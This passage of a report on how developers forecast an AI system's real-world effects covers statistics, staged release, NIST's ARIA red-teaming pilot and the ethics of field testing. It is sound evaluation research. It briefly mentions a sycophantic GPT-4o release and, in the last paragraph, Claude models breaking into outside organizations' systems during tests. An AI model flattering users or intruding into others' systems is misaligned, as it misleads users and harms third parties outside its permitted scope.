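The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Building the test from recent production conversations would make the assumption more plausible for ordinary users than for attackers. The researchers also tested forecasts only for sets up to about a thousand times larger than the original sample, while going from 3,000 conversations to 100 million is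 an increase of more than 30,000 times. They expect the method to work at that scale, but checking this would require millions or billions of queries.

Researchers can give a model the same query 500 times to see how its responses vary, but they have no equivalent way to measure human behavior, such as how often a patient would ignore the same advice.

### Measuring the gap

If a developer cannot reproduce the stakes or privacy of deployment, it can vary them within a trial and see whether the AI system's effect changes. For example, it could offer a large bonus to half the people with the system and half those without it. To forecast behavior at still higher stakes, it would have to assume the trend continues, which is risky, as the ultimatum games with very high stakes show.

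Such a trial also has to be large. Measuring a change in an effect takes four times as many participants as measuring the effect itself with the same precision. With 110 participants, a trial could reliably detect only changes of about one standard deviation or more, so finding no change would be weak evidence that the effect had stayed the same.

In a paired design, researchers test the same system in the laboratory and the field, then use the difference to correct later laboratory results. The insurer in the earlier example found an effect of 12 points in the laboratory and 3 in the field. Suppose a new version of its assistant scores 16 in the laboratory. The forecast for the field is 7 points if the gap is always 9 points, or 4 points if the field effect is always a quarter of the laboratory effect. One pair of results is not enough to tell which rule is right, and both may be wrong.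 The gap varied widely even among the three telephone bus systems.

The field result in a pair can be wrong too. List points out that researchers can enforce all four conditions for internal validity in a laboratory, but directly control only random assignment in a natural field experiment. For example, staff who have the assistant may share its answers with colleagues who don't, which would make its effect look too small and the lab-field gap too large.

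### Staged release and stopping rules

In a staged release, a developer gives a system to a small share of users and expands access only if the results are acceptable. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that many companies release products in phases anyway, so academics could study the effects at little extra cost. If the company randomly chooses who gets the system first, the people still waiting are a fair control group. If it starts with its keenest customers, selection bias will distort the comparison.

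A stopping rule specifies in advance which results will halt the release. Suppose a developer will tolerate one serious failure per 10,000 conversations. The developer needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is lower. But halting at the first failure would also stop 26 percent of models whose true rate is only 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit. Allowing one failure in about 47,000 conversations gives the same confidence and reduces these false alarms to 8 percent, but exposes more people to a model that may be unsafe.

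The developer must also decide how often to check the results. If it checks five times during the release whether users with the system differ from users without it, and treats any difference significant at the 5 percent level as real, it has about a 14 percent chance of finding a difference where none exists. Statisticians correct for this by setting a stricter threshold for each check.

Staged release relies on later users resembling the early ones and on any harm appearing before the next stage. The rule for stopping the release must also be based on measures that detect the harm. OpenAI's A/B tests of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o looked good, so a stopping rule based on the same measures would have let the release continue. A small first stage also cannot reveal effects that arise only when nearly everyone has the system, as with AI-written cover letters.

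### NIST's ARIA pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested the same AI applications in several ways through its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) program. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) describes three levels of testing. Model testing uses scripted prompts to check what an application can do. In red teaming, people try to make it fail, and in field testing, people use it normally.

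Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organizations submitted seven applications for the pilot. The applications had to plan a trip, plan a meal, or discuss a television series without giving away the plot. The television task stood in for keeping private or dangerous information secret. The red teaming took place in September and October 2024 and was open to any adult living in the United States. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that 457 people enrolled, and argue that developers' own red teams are often too uniform to find the full range of harms.

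In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) scored three of the applications from 0 to 10, with higher scores indicating a greater risk of invalid or unreliable output. The scores draw on 196 annotated sessions and the opinions of 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. The overall scores for the three levels are not directly comparable, because the scripted tests had no user questionnaire and used fewer of the annotators' questions. However, NIST (2025) published the score for each question, so readers can average the scores for the five questions that annotators answered at every level.

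| Application | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Television guide | 2.3 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Meal planner | 6.3 | 3.4 | 2.8 |

The travel planner looked better with scripted prompts than in field testing, and the meal planner looked much worse. If these differences are real, developers could not correct scripted results by applying the same adjustment to every application. But the samples were small, and Greenberg and colleagues did not estimate the uncertainty. NIST also warns against comparing the applications, because each had a different task.

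Greenberg and colleagues suggest three reasons for the meal planner's result. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may handle single automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real use. The first reason cannot explain the difference in the table, since annotators judged the conversations at all three levels. The third is plausible because the script asked for July 4 hamburgers and hot dogs seven times, adding a different condition almost every time, including "the more raw, the better."

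An application's overall risk score was the highest of its scores from the three levels of testing, so the meal planner's 6.3 came entirely from the scripted test. Taking the highest score is a cautious way to flag problems, but it poorly predicts how the application will usually perform.

Despite its name, the field testing was a laboratory human evaluation. Testers could choose their own destinations and dietary preferences, but NIST assigned their task and gave them a questionnaire afterwards. The pilot suggests that scripted and human tests can disagree. It does not show which better predicts behavior in deployment, because it did not compare the scores with what happened when people used the applications outside the tests.

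### Advice for people running trials

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed researchers, who described many practical problems with human uplift studies and suggested ways to reduce them.

| Problem | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|
| A study covers only some of the ways to reach a goal | Shared libraries of tasks, chosen with advice from experts in the subject |
| Studies compare AI with different alternatives | Standard control conditions for common settings |
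| Participants differ in their skill with AI | Measure skill, provide training or randomize within skill levels |
| The model changes during the study | Access to a fixed, labeled version |
| Members of the control group use AI | Monitor or block it, or let people admit to it afterwards without penalty |
| The relevant users are hard to recruit | Study phased product releases |
| Security or commercial secrecy limits what researchers can publish | Give fuller reports to approved readers |

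Limited task coverage is a particular problem for forecasts about misuse. One interviewee pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to a harmful goal does not rule out uplift on routes the researchers did not study. A safety claim based on a single task should therefore apply only to that task.

Another interviewee warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which the point of comparison keeps shifting. For example, a developer might restrict a model only if people score at least 5 points higher with it than with the previous model. Four successive models could each add 2 points without being restricted, even though people would score 8 points higher with the fourth than with the original. Comparing every model with the same early baseline would reveal the total increase.

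Some remedies make other problems worse. Paying participants for good results makes the stakes more realistic but also gives the control group a reason to cheat by using AI. A long study in a real workplace is closer to deployment, but participants have more time to share what they learn, and developers may replace the model before the study ends.

This advice comes from experience, and the interviews do not show whether following it makes forecasts more accurate. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, so the advice may not cover problems that developers encounter in their unpublished trials.

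*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* addresses similar concerns with 33 guidelines based on five principles. Four of the principles concern validity, and the fifth is that researchers should let others check their work. Under the guidelines, each study should state the users, tasks, organization and system version to which its result applies, and what further evidence would justify extending it. A developer that followed this advice would have to state its assumptions about deployment.

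The paper also sets a stricter statistical threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. This reduces false discoveries, but a trial would need about 70 percent more participants to have the same chance of detecting an effect. In a trial of dangerous capabilities, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake, so a developer should not treat a result that misses the stricter threshold as evidence of safety. The paper also recommends reporting confidence intervals, because the upper end of the interval shows how much uplift the trial has not ruled out.

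### Testing people who do not know

A field test can expose people to a harmful system without their consent. List defends experiments on unaware people by pointing out that companies and governments already change prices, products and policies for millions of people without asking them or carefully measuring the results. An experiment gives people much the same experience but also produces evidence. List adds that if awareness changes behavior, requiring that participants know about an experiment can produce misleading evidence and lead to worse policies for many more people.

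US research ethics standards allow some such studies. The Belmont Report, the 1979 basis for the country's rules, permits researchers to withhold information if doing so is truly necessary, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and they have an adequate plan to inform participants afterwards when appropriate. Federal regulations let ethics boards waive consent under similar conditions. These regulations generally cover research that federal agencies conduct or fund, so they often do not bind a company testing its own product.

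List's comparison is most convincing when the developer would otherwise release the system to everyone. Suppose a model fails in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and the developer takes three days to notice. At 100 million conversations a day, a full release would cause 300,000 failures, while a field test on 1 percent of conversations would cause 3,000. But if the developer could have found the problem in a trial with willing participants, it could have avoided those 3,000 failures too.

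List also argues that natural field experiments inherently pose minimal risk because they leave people's ordinary environment intact. This is reasonable for a new fundraising letter but much less convincing for a new AI model, because the model changes the user's environment and the test may be meant to find out how dangerous that change is. The risk is small if a photo editor sometimes picks ugly colors, but it is more than minimal if a chatbot might encourage someone to stop taking medication.

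List considers studies with consent ethically preferable when the results are not distorted by participants knowing about the study or choosing whether to join. Developers can also use such studies to look for serious harm before testing a system on people who do not know they are being studied, even if the estimated benefits are inaccurate.

Waiting for more tests can also harm patients. If a medical tool would prevent five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, and a group of clinics sees 20,000 patients a month, each month of delay results in 100 failures that the tool would have prevented. If the tool causes failures, the delay protects patients. The developer does not know beforehand which is true, so the case for waiting depends on how much the developer is likely to learn from another trial.

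A developer could compromise by asking users in advance whether they will accept occasional unannounced tests. Users who agreed would not know which conversations were tests, so being observed would probably change their behavior less than it would in a laboratory. But they might differ from users who refused. Their consent also would not cover third parties the system might harm, such as the outside organizations whose systems Claude models broke into during tests.
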